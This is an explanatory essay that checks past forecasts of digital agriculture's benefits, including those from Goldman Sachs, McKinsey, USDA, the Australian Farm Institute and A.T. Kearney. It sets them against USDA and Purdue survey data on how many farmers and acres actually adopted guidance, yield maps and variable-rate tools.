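# How Well Past Promises of Digital Agriculture Predicted Realized Benefits

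## Digital farming tools and how a forecast about them can be checked

Digital agriculture is the use of sensors, satellite positioning, software and data to run a farm. It includes advice that farmers receive by phone and precision agriculture, which uses positioning and sensors to manage parts of a field differently or steer machines more exactly. Most of the machinery depends on the Global Positioning System (GPS), which the US Department of Defense introduced in 1978. Civilians could use it from 1983, at first in a restricted form. McFadden, Njuki and Griffin (2023), in *Precision Agriculture in the Digital Era*, date the first commercial yield monitors to 1993, variable-rate equipment to 1995 and self-steering tractors to the late 1990s.

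Companies, researchers, banks and governments have forecast large gains from digital farming tools, including more grain, lower costs, cleaner rivers and big markets for equipment sellers. Enough time has passed to ask how well those forecasts predicted the benefits that farms and everyone else actually got. The comparison is easy to get wrong. A forecast of how many farmers will use a tool can be wrong while the forecast of how much it helps them is right, or the reverse, and people often quote figures for "adoption" or "benefit" that measure quite different things.

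### One cornfield, one season

Consider as an example a 160-acre cornfield in Iowa whose owner uses every digital farming tool available, though few farmers do. GAO's *Precision Agriculture* (2024), a technology assessment by the audit office of the US Congress, divides the crop year into pre-planting work, planting, the application of inputs (seed, water, fertilizer, pesticide), harvest, and a post-season review.

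Before planting, grid soil sampling is used to find out what the soil lacks. A technician divides the field into cells, takes soil cores from each at points located by GPS, and sends them to a laboratory. The usual cell is 2.5 acres, according to the *2025 Precision Agriculture Dealership Survey* (Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer, 2025), a long-running Purdue University poll of businesses that sell farmers seed, fertilizer and pesticide. At that size, this field would have 64 cells. Smaller cells would catch more of the variation in the soil but cost more in labor and tests. The results are made into a soil map, which an agronomist uses to write a prescription, a file that sets a rate of fertilizer or lime for each part of the field.

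In variable-rate application, a controller on the spreader checks the machine's position against the prescription file and raises or lowers the flow as it crosses the field. The farmer need not own the spreader, because dealers do much of this work for hire. The National Research Council's *Precision Agriculture in the 21st Century* (1997) already stressed that farmers buy the services of such a technology, with or without the equipment.

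At planting, automated guidance (autosteer) keeps the tractor on a set line so that neighboring passes neither overlap nor leave bare strips. Ordinary GPS, which on a smartphone is accurate to about 5 meters, is not precise enough for this. A base station at a known location compares its GPS position with its true one and sends moving equipment the correction, which makes the equipment's position accurate to within centimeters. An older device, the lightbar, only shows the driver which way to steer. Where the field narrows and some overlap is unavoidable, section control shuts off individual planter rows over ground that is already seeded. The planter can also follow its own prescription and sow more thickly on better soil.

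In summer the same section control shuts off nozzles on the sprayer. Imagery from satellites, aircraft or drones shows where the corn looks thin or pale, but not whether the cause is a nitrogen shortage, standing water or disease, so somebody still has to check on foot. Some newer sprayers use cameras and software to recognize weeds and spray only those.

As a combine cuts the crop and separates the grain, its yield monitor records how much each part of the field produces. One sensor measures the flow of grain and another its moisture, because water adds weight that buyers don't pay for. A GPS receiver records the location, and software turns the data into a yield map. One year's map is weak evidence, because a low corner that does well in a dry summer may flood in a wet one. McFadden and colleagues warn that a farmer without a long yield history can easily misread the map.

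Over the winter, all of this goes into a farm data platform, software that stores soil tests, yield maps and machine records together, often on a company's servers. The owner or a dealer can then look for the seed variety or fertilizer rate that was profitable. Some dealers pool the records of many farms to improve their recommendations.

### Tools that do a job and tools that inform

A guidance system steers the tractor straighter as soon as a dealer installs it, whatever the farmer knows about soil. Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer observe that guidance and section controllers need little information beyond GPS coordinates. A yield map, by contrast, changes nothing in the field until the farmer interprets it and changes a practice the following year.

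Economists call guidance systems and similar tools embodied-knowledge technologies, because the know-how is built into the machine, and call yield monitors and grid soil sampling information-intensive. Griffin and Yeager (2019), in *How Quickly Do Farmers Adopt Technology?*, measured the lag between a tool's arrival on the market and its adoption on 608 Kansas farms, and found that farmers adopted embodied-knowledge tools sooner. Fiechter (2026), in *Extracting Value from Precision Agriculture Technology is Difficult*, concludes that the financial return depends both on owning the equipment and on having the knowledge and systems to use it.

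Variable-rate application falls between the two. The spreader follows the rates in its file, but how good those rates are depends on the soil samples, the agronomist's rule for converting a test result into a rate, and the crop's response that year. Farmers can also have their soil sampled without going on to vary the rate. Over twenty years of dealers' estimates, precision soil sampling covered more acres than variable-rate fertilizer, usually by a few percentage points. A forecaster who multiplies sales of soil tests by the gain from perfect fertilizing will therefore overestimate the benefit even if the sales forecast is exactly right.

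### Counting farms, acres or dealers

An adoption rate can be a share of farms, of acres or of dealers. If a county has nine farms of 100 acres and one of 2,100, and only the big farm uses autosteer, the adoption rate is 10 percent by farms and 70 percent by acres.

The actual gap between the share of farms that use a tool and the share of land they hold is also wide. McFadden and colleagues report that in 2019 roughly 12 percent of US farms used GPS in production, and that those farms held 40 percent of the land. Large farms adopt more, and most farms are small. The US Department of Agriculture counts any place that sells, or normally would sell, at least $1,000 of agricultural products a year as a farm. GAO estimates that farms producing up to $100,000 of goods make up about 81 percent of all farms but work only about 30 percent of the land.

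The wording of a survey question matters as much as the unit it measures. The USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025) reports that 22 percent of farms used precision agriculture in 2025, but it counts any farm that used at least one such practice on crops or livestock in the past year. The examples range from GPS guidance to electronic ear tags and robotic milking, so the figure cannot be used to test a forecast about variable-rate fertilizer on corn.

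Counting dealers tends to give the highest numbers, because a dealer who offers a service on one field counts the same as one who performs it across a whole county. CropLife's *Precision Ag's Changing Landscape* (2026), which covers the latest round of the Purdue survey, reports that 78 percent of dealers offer variable-rate fertilizer, but the same dealers estimate that it is used on less than half the acres in their area. The 78 percent also can't be compared directly with figures from 2023 or earlier, which were shares of all dealers surveyed. Since 2024 the percentage has covered only dealers who spread fertilizer for customers, after the survey found that just 58 percent did. If 58 of 100 dealers spread fertilizer and 50 of them vary the rate, the old method gives 50 percent and the new one 86.

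### Which benefit

"Benefit" has at least five meanings in this literature, and a tool can deliver one without the others.

A farmer's cost of growing grain can fall even when yield, the grain harvested per acre, stays the same. AgManager.info (2020), Kansas State University's farm-management site, cites a calculation that a farmer with automated guidance could work 3,335 acres in good time with equipment that would otherwise cover 3,000. Spreading the same fixed cost over more land cuts it by a tenth per acre.

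A farm's profit from a service is the value of the extra grain minus the cost of the service. If a service adds $25 of grain per acre and costs $15, the farm gains $10 per acre. A study that counts only the grain will report two and a half times the farmer's gain, and a study that adds the dealer's $15 of revenue to the $25 of grain counts the $15 twice.

Pollution is a separate matter because people downstream do not pay the farmer for cleaner water. It falls if variable-rate spreading reduces the fertilizer that leaves the field. But a prescription map can shift fertilizer from poor ground to good without changing the total, which may raise yield while reducing river pollution much less.

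Vendor revenue can rise while farms gain nothing, or be absent where farms do well. It also does not guarantee the seller a profit. In CropLife's summary of the 2026 survey, 64 percent of dealers still make money on soil sampling and variable-rate fertilizer, while 33 percent lose money on some newer systems such as weed-detecting sprayers. Neither figure directly measures what the customers earned.

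Farmers also buy digital tools for benefits that don't appear in their accounts, such as less fatigue after a long day in the cab. A profit forecast does not count these benefits.

### Forecasts and potential estimates

A forecast can be checked if it names a quantity, a date and any condition it depends on. A hypothetical example is "In 2030 farmers will use variable-rate fertilizer on 60 percent of Iowa's corn acres, provided corn stays above $4 a bushel." Anyone with a survey of fertilizer use and a record of corn prices could check this in 2031. If corn fell below $4, the forecast would be untested rather than wrong, so the condition has to be stated beforehand.

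Many statements about digital agriculture are hard to check because they leave out an amount or a date. McFadden and colleagues write that digitalization "has the potential to increase efficiency in the farm sector", which no harvest data could disprove. In *AEM Releases Updated Report on the Benefits of Precision Agriculture*, the US equipment makers' association estimates that crop production would rise a further 6 percent if adoption increased, but it doesn't say by what year.

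That last figure is a potential estimate, meaning what a technology could yield if everyone, or at least many more people, used it well. Even a sound potential estimate can be a poor prediction for a particular year. The National Research Council distinguished two things that a forecast for a specific date must get right but a potential estimate can leave out. The first is the ceiling, the share of farmers who will eventually use the tool. It depends almost entirely on whether the tool is profitable, so it differs between regions and crops. The second is how fast use approaches that ceiling, which also depends on learning, risk, the spread of information and the supply of people who can run the equipment. Use typically follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, so a forecaster who projects the fast growth forward will overestimate later use.

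Forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict. According to the Council, sellers of drip irrigation in the 1970s promised more than their systems delivered, and disappointed growers then put off adopting it, which significantly slowed the spread of a technique that later did well.

### The arithmetic

For any one tool and any one kind of benefit in a given year,

total benefit = share of acres using the tool × gain per acre on those acres × acres.

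The share in the formula has to be a share of acres. Using the 12 percent of farms instead of the 40 percent of land would shrink the answer by more than two thirds, and using a dealer percentage would usually inflate it. The gain has to be an average over the acres that use the tool, compared with what those acres would have done without it. This gain is hard to observe. McFadden and colleagues explain that in comparisons between commercial farms, the skill of the managers who buy a tool can be mistaken for the effect of the tool, while field trials tend to overstate the effect because they run under conditions that ordinary farms rarely match.

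The three terms also affect one another. If the farms with the most to gain buy first, the average gain falls as adoption rises, so multiplying early users' results by an adoption share near 100 percent can overstate the total benefit. Learning can have the opposite effect. The number of acres can also change. Center-pivot irrigation, in which a long sprinkler arm sweeps a circle around a well, let farmers grow corn on sandy High Plains soils that people had thought unsuitable.

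A forecast can be checked with the measured-to-forecast ratio, which is the measured outcome divided by the forecast outcome for the same quantity and date. A ratio below 1 means the forecast was too high. Because the identity multiplies its terms, the ratios for those terms multiply too. Suppose a forecaster predicted that in year ten farmers would use a tool on 60 percent of a region's 10 million corn acres and gain $20 of profit on each of those acres, but surveys and farm accounts for that year showed lower use and a smaller gain per acre. Both ratios would be below 1, and the ratio for total profit would be lower than either.

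| | Forecast | Measured | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of acres using the tool | 60% | 36% | 0.6 |
| Gain per acre on those acres | $20 | $10 | 0.5 |
| Acres | 10 million | 10 million | 1.0 |
| Total benefit | $120 million | $36 million | 0.3 |

Neither error looks severe on its own, but together they leave less than a third of the promised money. Someone who checked only the adoption survey would score the forecast at 0.6 and think it merely optimistic. Errors can also cancel. If farmers had used the tool on 80 percent of acres and gained $15 on each, the total would have been exactly $120 million, matching the forecast even though both estimates behind it were wrong.

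## How the large forecasts of yield and value were calculated

Most readers encounter each large forecast as a single number, such as 70 percent more crops or $500 billion of extra value. To calculate it, an analyst has to assume a gain per acre, the share of acres that will see that gain, and the size of the harvest. Readers can usually infer these assumptions from the published figures, and the assumptions determine whether anyone can check the forecast later.

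### Adding up to 70 percent

In *Precision Farming* (July 2016), Revich, Koort and colleagues, analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, told stock investors that crop yields could rise 70 percent by 2050 and that farm technology could become a $240 billion market.

The forecasters started by estimating food demand. They expected the population to grow 35 percent by 2050 and people to eat more meat, which takes two to seven pounds of grain per pound to produce. They estimated that food demand would grow about 1.5 percent a year, or nearly 70 percent over 35 years. Because they expected new farmland to add only about 4 percent, almost all of the increase would have to come from higher yields.

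The analysts then gave each of five tools a yield gain: 18 percent for precise fertilizer application, 13 percent for precision planting, 13 percent for replacing heavy tractors with fleets of small driverless ones that pack down the soil less, 10 percent for irrigation and 4 percent for spraying. These gains add up to 58 percent. In their chart, the analysts added the dollar value of these gains, and of two more items, to the $1,158 billion that the world's crops were worth in 2015, which brought the total increase to the published 70 percent. Multiplying the five gains together gives a similar figure, 72 percent (1.18 × 1.13 × 1.13 × 1.04 × 1.10 = 1.72), but the analysts did not use that method.

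| Item | Added value | Share of 2015 crop value | Gains that users or sellers reported, from the same report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision fertilizer | $212 billion | 18% | 10–15% |
| Precision planting | $145 billion | 13% | 3–8% from planting two seed types, 5–20% from varying the seed rate |
| Less soil compaction | $145 billion | 13% | 10–15% (industry estimates; driverless fleets were still in development) |
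| Precision irrigation | $116 billion | 10% | 10–15% on switching from flooding to center pivots |
| Precision spraying | $48 billion | 4% | about 4% (experts' estimate) |
| Moisture sensing | $19 billion | 2% | 3% |
| Other | $125 billion | 11% | none |
| Total | $810 billion | 70% | |

The item called "Other" is bigger than irrigation. It covers field monitoring, data management and whatever else remained, and it is the only large item for which Revich and colleagues give no yield gain. They also say farmers use field monitoring with spraying, fertilizing and planting tools, so part of its value may already be counted under those tools. With "Other" included, supply in 2050 almost exactly matches their figure for demand. That may be a coincidence, but with such a large leftover item, the 70 percent is less of a "bottom-up estimate" than they claim.

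Adding the gains, like multiplying them, assumes that no two tools recover the same bushels. Suppose a sandy patch yields 30 bushels an acre less than the rest of a field because nitrogen washes out of it and the corn dries up in July. Tested one at a time, better-placed fertilizer might recover 15 bushels, a hardier seed 15 and precise irrigation 20. These gains add up to 50 bushels, but the shortfall is only 30, so the sum counts some bushels more than once.

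The gains forecast for single tools were also high compared with the evidence the analysts collected, most clearly for fertilizer. Companies that sold precision fertilizer products told them yields rose by 10 to 15 percent, but the chart uses 18 percent. An executive at Trimble, a maker of GPS equipment and application controllers, gave a far smaller figure for the basic variable-rate equipment then in use. He or she put the gain at 10 percent on 10 to 15 percent of the field, which is 1 to 1.5 percent averaged over the whole field. Revich and colleagues expected much more from nitrogen sensors and software that were just reaching the market, so most of the 18 percent depended on products that farmers had barely begun to use.

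For planting, the analysts had a small real-world test. Terry Jones, whose business worked some 58,000 acres in the United States and Brazil, tried a planter that switches between two kinds of seed as the soil changes. He reported a gain of 12 bushels of corn an acre, or 7 to 8 percent, worth $42 an acre at $3.50 a bushel. The analysts set their estimate higher because they expected better use of field data to improve planting decisions. Jones had also told them that data products were disappointing, and that none yet combined a field's history, weather and fertilizer levels in one usable place.

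Soil experts estimated that compaction by large machines cuts yields by up to 13 percent, but the chart applies the full 13 percent to the entire world crop. Large parts of that crop grow where no heavy tractor has driven. *Yield of Dreams* (Lowenberg-DeBoer, 2017) describes parts of the developing world where small farmers working by hand still dominate. The irrigation figure has the same problem. Revich and colleagues put irrigated land at under 15 percent of US farmland. A gain of 10 to 15 percent on those fields would raise the average yield over all US farmland by about 2 percent if every acre counted equally. There is more room for improvement elsewhere, because more than 90 percent of irrigation outside the United States is done by flooding, but raising yields by 10 percent across the whole world's crops would still require irrigating a great deal of land that now depends on rain.

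The percentages came mostly from interviews. Revich and colleagues held more than 60, with farmers, academics, dealers, investors, start-ups and established companies, and they write that they initially doubted cautious farmers would adopt the tools quickly. Their list of contacts names 32 companies, most of which sell equipment, software, seed or fertilizer, but only one farm business and one farmers' data-sharing network. The companies know their products well but have an incentive to describe them favorably. Trimble supplied figures for most of the tools, and Goldman was recommending Trimble's shares at the time. The report's cover carries the bank's standard notice that it does or seeks to do business with companies covered in its research.

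### From extra crops to a $240 billion market

Seventy percent of $1,158 billion is $810 billion, which the analysts round to $800 billion of additional crop revenue a year. They assume that the companies selling the tools keep 30 percent of it, which gives the $240 billion market. Seed companies kept 30 percent in the decades when better seed raised yields. Revich and colleagues mention that makers of some industrial products have kept as little as 15 percent. When truck manufacturers improved fuel economy in 2015, for example, an owner saved $15,000 over five years and paid $2,000 to $3,000 more for the truck. At 15 percent, the market would be $120 billion.

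The revenue figure uses 2016 crop prices. If farmers grew 70 percent more while demand grew less, prices would fall and much of the gain would go to buyers. The analysts saw this happen on a smaller scale in the US, where farm margins rose from 17 to 27 percent while ethanol plants were buying up corn, then fell to 13 percent once supply overtook that demand, even though yields were well above their starting level. Over the long run, they expected landowners to sell 70 percent more at roughly the usual margins, which are cyclical.

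Adoption affects the forecast more than the size of the harvest or the vendors' share does. The $800 billion estimate assumes that "all of the technologies are fully adopted globally by 2050". When the Goldman report came out, variable-rate application had been on sale for two decades. Lowenberg-DeBoer wrote a year later that its adoption rate had yet to pass 20 percent (he does not specify farms or acres), even with subsidies in parts of the United States and Europe, because soil tests and recommendation maps remained expensive. Trimble estimated that 40 percent of US farmers used basic variable-rate fertilizing. If use of every tool stopped at 20 percent of the world's acres, and each of those acres gained everything the analysts expected, the added value would be $162 billion instead of $810 billion. Vendors would take in $49 billion at a 30 percent share and $24 billion at 15 percent.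 Together, the lower adoption rate and the lower share shrink the market by nine tenths, and both are within the range of figures that people in the trade were quoting at the time.

A 70 percent gain over the 35 years from 2015 is about 1.5 percent a year, or 1.6 percent if counted from 2016. Comparing that rate directly with national yield statistics would be misleading, because the 70 percent is supposed to come from precision tools alone. The analysts' chart for US corn shows yields rising from 165 to 281 bushels an acre with only those tools. They also expect seed companies to keep adding about 2 bushels an acre every year through breeding, or another 70 bushels over 35 years. A corn yield of 281 bushels in 2050 would therefore not confirm the forecast, since better seed could account for well over half of the rise.

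### What better connections could be worth

A later group of estimates attributed the benefit to internet access, which many newer tools need to send data from the field. The largest came from the consulting firm McKinsey, whose *Agriculture’s connected future*, published in October 2020, estimated that better-connected farming would add $500 billion in value to the world economy by 2030, an increase of 7 to 9 percent over what agriculture would otherwise produce. Two of the firm's own research units made the estimate.

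McKinsey chose five uses of connected equipment and estimated a range of value for each. Crop monitoring comes to $130–175 billion, drones to $85–115 billion, livestock monitoring to $70–90 billion, self-driving machinery to $50–60 billion, and the management of buildings and equipment to $40–60 billion. The low ends add up to $375 billion and the high ends to $500 billion, so McKinsey's "more than $500 billion" is the top of its range. Its percentage estimate seems to cover the whole range, because $375 billion and $500 billion are about 7 and 9 percent of a total near $5.5 trillion.

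McKinsey then adds almost $120 billion for the time that connected tools would save farmers who work alone, mainly in Asia and Africa, which brings the total to more than $620 billion. It says this depends on network coverage, which it expects to reach only about 25 percent in Africa and the poorer parts of Asia and Latin America. It also reports that only about a quarter of US farms used any connected equipment to access data, and that farms with good connections were slow to buy digital tools because nobody had sufficiently proven their effect. If that is why farmers hold back, building more networks will not by itself produce the $500 billion.

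The US government had made a similar argument the year before, in support of its program to extend broadband. USDA (2019), the US Department of Agriculture, announced on April 30 that broadband and new precision tools together could bring at least $47 billion in national benefits every year. It also gave the benefit as nearly 18 percent of farm production if the supply of both met farmers' estimated demand. That is a milder condition than Goldman's, since it doesn't require every farmer to want the tools. Hurst (2019), in *Statement of Blake Hurst*, testified to Congress for the American Farm Bureau Federation, the country's largest general farm organization, and gave the breakdown:

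| Part of farming | Yearly gross benefit |
|---|---|
| Livestock and dairy | $20.6 billion |
| Specialty crops (fruit, vegetables and similar) | $13.3 billion |
| Row crops (corn, soybeans and similar) | $13.1 billion |
| Total | $47.0 billion |

Hurst pairs the 18 percent with a higher estimate of $64.5 billion. If $64.5 billion is 18 percent of production, $47 billion is about 13 percent, so the department announced its low dollar figure with its high percentage.

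Nearly half of the benefit for specialty crops, $6.4 billion, comes from farmers selling directly to consumers online. The department estimated that a grower selling this way would earn 50 percent more per unit of apples and 649 percent more per unit of salad mix. Wholesalers and grocers now earn much of that money for washing, packing, moving and selling the food. A grower who takes over this work also takes on its costs, and the shops lose the sales. Direct selling may be profitable for the farm, but it adds much less than $6.4 billion to the national economy.

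The estimate also leaves out the cost of the networks and machines. *Want Next Generation Precision Agriculture?* (McBeath, 2019) quotes the department's explanation that no clear public data existed on where broadband already ran or which farms already owned connected devices. That is a fair reason, but the figure was meant to support spending on rural networks, and an estimate of benefits alone can't show that the spending is worthwhile. Only about $18 billion of the $47 billion depends on broadband.

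The Australian forecast is the most carefully worded. In *Accelerating precision agriculture to decision agriculture*, Perrett, Heath and colleagues (2017) worked with economic modelers to estimate that "unconstrained" use of data in farm decisions would raise the gross value of production by A$20.3 billion, or 25 percent, from its 2014–15 level, and national income by A$24.6 billion. They modeled changes in farm practice rather than particular tools, which avoids double-counting the benefits of tools that overlap. They did the work for the Australian Farm Institute, with funding from a federal research program and backing from all fifteen of the country's rural research corporations.

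Forestry supplies A$5.5 billion of the A$20.3 billion gain, more than a quarter, according to *Forestry sector poised to outperform with ‘digital agriculture’*, a notice from FWPA, the forest industry's research body. The sector's boundary is also unclear. If A$20.3 billion is 25 percent of the sector's output, the sector produced about A$81 billion in 2014–15. A later scholarly review, *Current status of and future opportunities for digital agriculture in Australia*, gives A$67 billion for farming, fishing and forestry in 2019–20. Either output fell by a sixth in five years or the two totals count different things, and anyone checking whether the 25 percent gain occurred would need to know which.

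### A billion more people by 2026

On October 19, 2016, the consulting firm A.T. Kearney released "Agriculture Is Fertile Ground for Digitization", a report on what sensors, drones and shared farm data could do for growers and their suppliers. Its widely repeated claim was that digital tools would make it possible to feed another billion people within ten years, a deadline that has now passed.

News accounts differed on how strongly the firm had stated its claim. Trade Arabia's *Agriculture 'fertile ground for digitization'* (2016) reported that a digital revolution "will improve yields" enough to feed the extra billion. Food Dive, a trade news site, wrote that the new methods could bring major gains, "possibly" enough for a billion. Brownfield Ag News' *Study* used "could" and added that the same consultants expected growth in demand for farm products to slow. Dave Donnan, a partner in the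 firm and a co-author, explained the mechanism to Food Dive. Sensors record soil moisture and the fertilizer and pesticide that each small area receives, the farmer compares those records with yields and weather, and patterns emerge once hundreds of farms pool their data. His explanation includes neither a yield gain per acre nor a number of acres, so a reader cannot calculate the total gain from it.

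The world had about 7.5 billion people in 2016, so feeding another billion on the same diet would take roughly 13 percent more food, all of which digital tools would have to supply. Even if the whole world had caught up with the United States, where farms that used GPS held 40 percent of the land in 2019, each of those acres would have to yield about a third more than it would without the tools. That is slightly more than the Goldman analysts expected by 2050 from precision fertilizer and precision planting combined, with every acre using both at full effect. If only 20 percent of acres used the tools, the gain would have to be about two thirds. Even without harvest data, this arithmetic shows that the claim was almost certainly far too high as a prediction for October 2026. If it meant only that digital tools could "possibly" do this, no outcome would count against it. The world's farms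 may well feed several hundred million more people than they did in 2016, but seed, fertilizer, irrigation and new land all contributed, so that increase alone is weak evidence about digital tools.

Donnan also published an article under the report's title, which helps explain the report's tone. The article urges the big agricultural companies to move into digital services quickly, while they are still strong. A large round number helps make that case whether or not the forecast comes true on time.

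### Were these ever predictions?

People who produce such figures can reasonably argue that governments and investors need an estimate of potential value to decide whether an obstacle is worth removing. Such an estimate doesn't predict that everybody will remove the obstacle, so low adoption by farmers doesn't prove it wrong. By this standard, the Australian study holds up well. Perrett and colleagues call their figure the "size of the prize" and describe uptake so far as underwhelming compared with the hype. They list barriers that include patchy data, poor rural connections and farmers' distrust of companies that hold their records, and write that until these are removed, the value will remain "potential rather than delivered". The project's final report, published by the Cotton Research and Development Corporation (CRDC 2018), also makes the A$20.3 billion conditional, attributing it to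 digital farming "with maturity".

The Goldman report is harder to defend this way. Its cover refers to potential, and page eight states the condition of full adoption. But the report also says that "we forecast a 70% increase in crop output", that the necessary technology "is now in place", and that landowners "will ultimately achieve" the higher volumes. Goldman Sachs' *Precision Farming* (2016), a web page that promoted the research that September, said that the next stage of growth in food production "will come from" greater precision in farming. An investor would reasonably have taken these statements as the bank's view of what would happen, since its advice to buy shares in the companies makes sense only if it held that view.

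USDA and McKinsey mostly used "could" when describing their estimates. Some of their wording still favors higher figures, such as the department's "at least", which is odd for a total that omits every cost. The wording changed more when others repeated the numbers. The title of the Farm Bureau's own analysis, which Hurst attached to the testimony, uses "Leads to" to link broadband to nearly $65 billion a year, although the estimate, according to its text, ignores the cost of implementation. BroadbandNow's *Deploying Broadband to Rural Farmland Would Pay for Itself with Precision Agriculture* states that broadband "would generate" the $65 billion. This credits broadband with the whole benefit, although most of it didn't depend on broadband by the department's count.

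The Australian figure was also distorted as some sources repeated it, although the original report had presented it carefully. The Australian Department of Agriculture kept the hedge, writing that digital technologies "could help" raise output by more than A$20 billion a year. NFF's *New report finds 24 billion reasons to end the #datadrought*, a release from the National Farmers' Federation, linked the sum to the industry's goal of A$100 billion in output by 2030, although the estimate had no date. The Wimmera Mail-Times, a regional newspaper, then told its readers that the institute "predicts" up to A$20 billion for agriculture's "bottom line by 2050", turning a potential gain in gross output into a predicted gain in profit.

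The defense that these figures were estimates of potential works for people who stated their conditions and kept to them, but not for readers who came across the number later. Even a careful estimate of potential can be wrong about how much a tool does when a farmer uses it properly. If precision fertilizer raises yields by 2 percent on farms that use it well, then the 18 percent in the Goldman chart is wrong as an estimate of potential, however many farmers eventually buy the equipment.

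### What can be scored later, and what never can

Researchers can therefore already test the gain per acre for most of the items in Goldman's forecast. Field trials of variable-rate fertilizer and seed provide direct evidence on the two largest items that farmers could already buy in some form. The gain from reducing soil compaction cannot be tested until fleets of small driverless tractors are common enough to compare with heavy tractors.

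It is too early to check the totals. McKinsey's figure is for 2030, and it estimates the value that better connections will add to agriculture. Statistical offices will measure agriculture's value that year, but not what it would have been without those connections. The fairest test will be to measure how many farms adopted each of the five uses and what they gained. Goldman's forecast runs to 2050, and a slow first decade doesn't refute it, because new tools normally spread slowly at first. Its estimate of the vendor market will be the easiest part to check, since most of the large sellers publish their revenue. Monsanto's target for its farm-data service, which Revich and colleagues also passed on, came due much sooner. The yield forecast assumes full adoption, so if farmers in 2050 use the tools on only part of the world's land, a defender can reply that this condition never held.

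The American and Australian totals can never be checked as they stand. USDA's benefit arrives "every year" once supply meets demand, but USDA gives no year for when that happens. The Australian benefit arrives when the constraints are gone. If neither country had gained anything by 2040, that would show only that the estimators' own conditions had not yet been met.

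## What farm surveys show about adoption

Forecasts of how many farmers will use a tool are easier to check than forecasts of what the tool will be worth. USDA has surveyed crop farmers about precision equipment since 1996, and Purdue University has surveyed dealers for just as long. The forecasts from those years are less useful for this comparison than the surveys, because most describe the speed and shape of adoption and few give a percentage for a given year.

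### What people expected in the 1990s

Enthusiasts expected precision agriculture to spread as hybrid corn had, with the share of users following a smooth S-curve. Companies began selling hybrid seed widely in the Midwest in the early 1930s. A few Indiana farmers tried it, large numbers followed within a decade, and by about 1950 most of those who would ever plant it were doing so. Lowenberg-DeBoer (1997), in *Bumpy Road to Adoption of Precision Agriculture*, described this scenario but argued that use would instead rise, stall and rise again, as it had with tractors.

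Lowenberg-DeBoer suggested that precision farming in 1997 was still at the stage steam tractors had reached in the 1890s. Those tractors were profitable only on very large, stoneless fields where labor was expensive, as in California and the Red River Valley of North Dakota. Corn Belt farms later mechanized with small gasoline engines, rubber tires and tractors that could work between rows of growing corn, though a careful analyst in the 1890s would have thought this unlikely.

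He expected uneven adoption for four reasons. Farmers could not yet buy a complete system, only parts that were profitable on some farms. The parts were easy to tinker with, so people would keep changing them. Getting the most from yield and soil records probably required pooling them across many farms, and no organization was set up to do that well. The government was also doing less to stabilize crop prices, which exposed farmers to the kind of slump that had delayed the adoption of tractors in the 1920s and 1930s.

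Lowenberg-DeBoer expected farmers to ask harder questions about returns once corn fell below $2 a bushel. He also doubted that farmers should analyze their own data, and compared the idea to early schemes for farmers to produce their own hybrid seed. He wrote that farmers would probably find a profitable use for satellite positioning, but that nobody knew yet what it would be.

*Adoption of Precision Agriculture* (1997), a chapter in the National Research Council's book on the subject, also predicted uneven progress, because the equipment was costly and the skills and software would take time to develop. Few farmers were using the tools yet. Farmers had about 9,000 yield monitors in 1996, up from 2,000 a year earlier, and manufacturers had sold about 1,600 variable-rate fertilizer systems.

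The committee expected more interest where crops were valuable and sensitive to fertilizer. Its example was sugar beets, which lose quality with too much fertilizer as well as too little. A growers' cooperative in the Red River Valley had just increased its grid soil sampling from 13,000 acres to 130,000 in one year. The committee was right about sugar beets. By 2016 growers in the valley were varying the nitrogen rate on 53 percent of their sugar beet land, nearly twice the share of US corn land on which farmers varied fertilizer or lime that year.

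In 1999 the trade magazine now called CropLife published "Dealership 2010", an illustrated set of 25 predictions about the farm-supply business. Twenty years later, the magazine's editors judged in *Our Not-So-Crystal Ball in Precision Agriculture* that about half had come true and several others partly had. Their worst miss was a barcode on every package that would track a product from factory to field. They gave themselves partial credit for predicting sensors that measure the soil and adjust the application on the spot, which exist for irrigation but are far less widespread than they had imagined.

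That score is generous. The editors judged their own predictions for 2010 almost a decade after that year, so one that came true in 2017 could count as correct. The column also describes only three of the 25 predictions.

### The federal record, tool by tool

The best American evidence on the use of digital agriculture comes from USDA's Agricultural Resource Management Survey, which covers each major crop every four to six years. Interviewers visit a sample of farms and ask about one randomly chosen field on each. USDA then projects the answers to all the acres planted to the surveyed crop.

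In the survey rounds from 1996 to 2019 that McFadden and colleagues assembled, farmers used guidance on 5.3 percent of corn acres in 2001 and 58.4 percent in 2016. Precision Farming Dealer's *Precision Ag Slowly Gains Acceptance* gives a figure of 45 percent for 2010. All three figures include lightbars, so automated steering alone must have started below 5.3 percent. USDA stopped counting lightbars in 2018 because so few farmers still used them.

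Variable-rate application started several years before guidance but ended up on a much smaller share of acres. Farmers used it on 11.5 percent of corn acres in 2005, about 22 percent in 2010 and 37.4 percent in 2016. The gap between the two technologies is wider on other crops. The table gives the latest figures in McFadden and colleagues' series, except for guidance on winter wheat, which comes from *USDA Issues Report on the Adoption of Auto-Steer and Guidance Systems*, a USDA release reprinted by Agri Marketing.

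| Crop and survey year | Guidance | Yield maps | Any variable-rate application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, 2016 | 58% | 44% | 37% |
| Soybeans, 2018 | 54% | 44% | 25% |
| Winter wheat, 2017 | 56% | 21% | 19% |
| Cotton, 2019 | 65% | 15% | 23% |
| Sorghum, 2019 | 73% | 23% | 14% |

McFadden and colleagues put adoption of yield maps, soil maps and variable-rate equipment at between 5 and 25 percent of planted acres for winter wheat, cotton, sorghum and rice, more than two decades after the tools went on sale. Soil maps made with GPS had the lowest adoption. Farmers used them on 21.5 percent of corn acres in 2016 and about 6 percent of wheat and sorghum acres, and for several crops that share has barely changed since around 2010.

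Many farmers used steering guidance but no maps, variable-rate equipment or aerial imagery. This was the case on 39 percent of winter wheat acres and 36 percent of cotton acres. Farmers used variable-rate equipment alone on only about 2 percent of acres in each crop. Corn growers were the most likely to combine maps, variable rates and guidance, which they did on 23 percent of acres.

Counts of equipment can overstate how much farmers use the data it collects. Corn farmers harvested 61 percent of their acres with a yield monitor in 2010 and roughly two thirds in 2016, partly because manufacturers fit monitors to nearly every new combine. But farmers made a yield map for only 44 percent of corn acres in 2016.

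Using survey results up to about 2010, Schimmelpfennig and Ebel concluded in *On the Doorstep of the Information Age*, an August 2011 USDA report, that adoption had been "less rapid than envisioned a decade ago". Yield monitors had reached more than 40 percent of grain acres, but very few farmers had taken up GPS maps or variable-rate application. The report is the closest thing to an official assessment of the 1990s forecasts, but it gives no ratio of actual to predicted adoption because nobody had recorded an agreed forecast figure.

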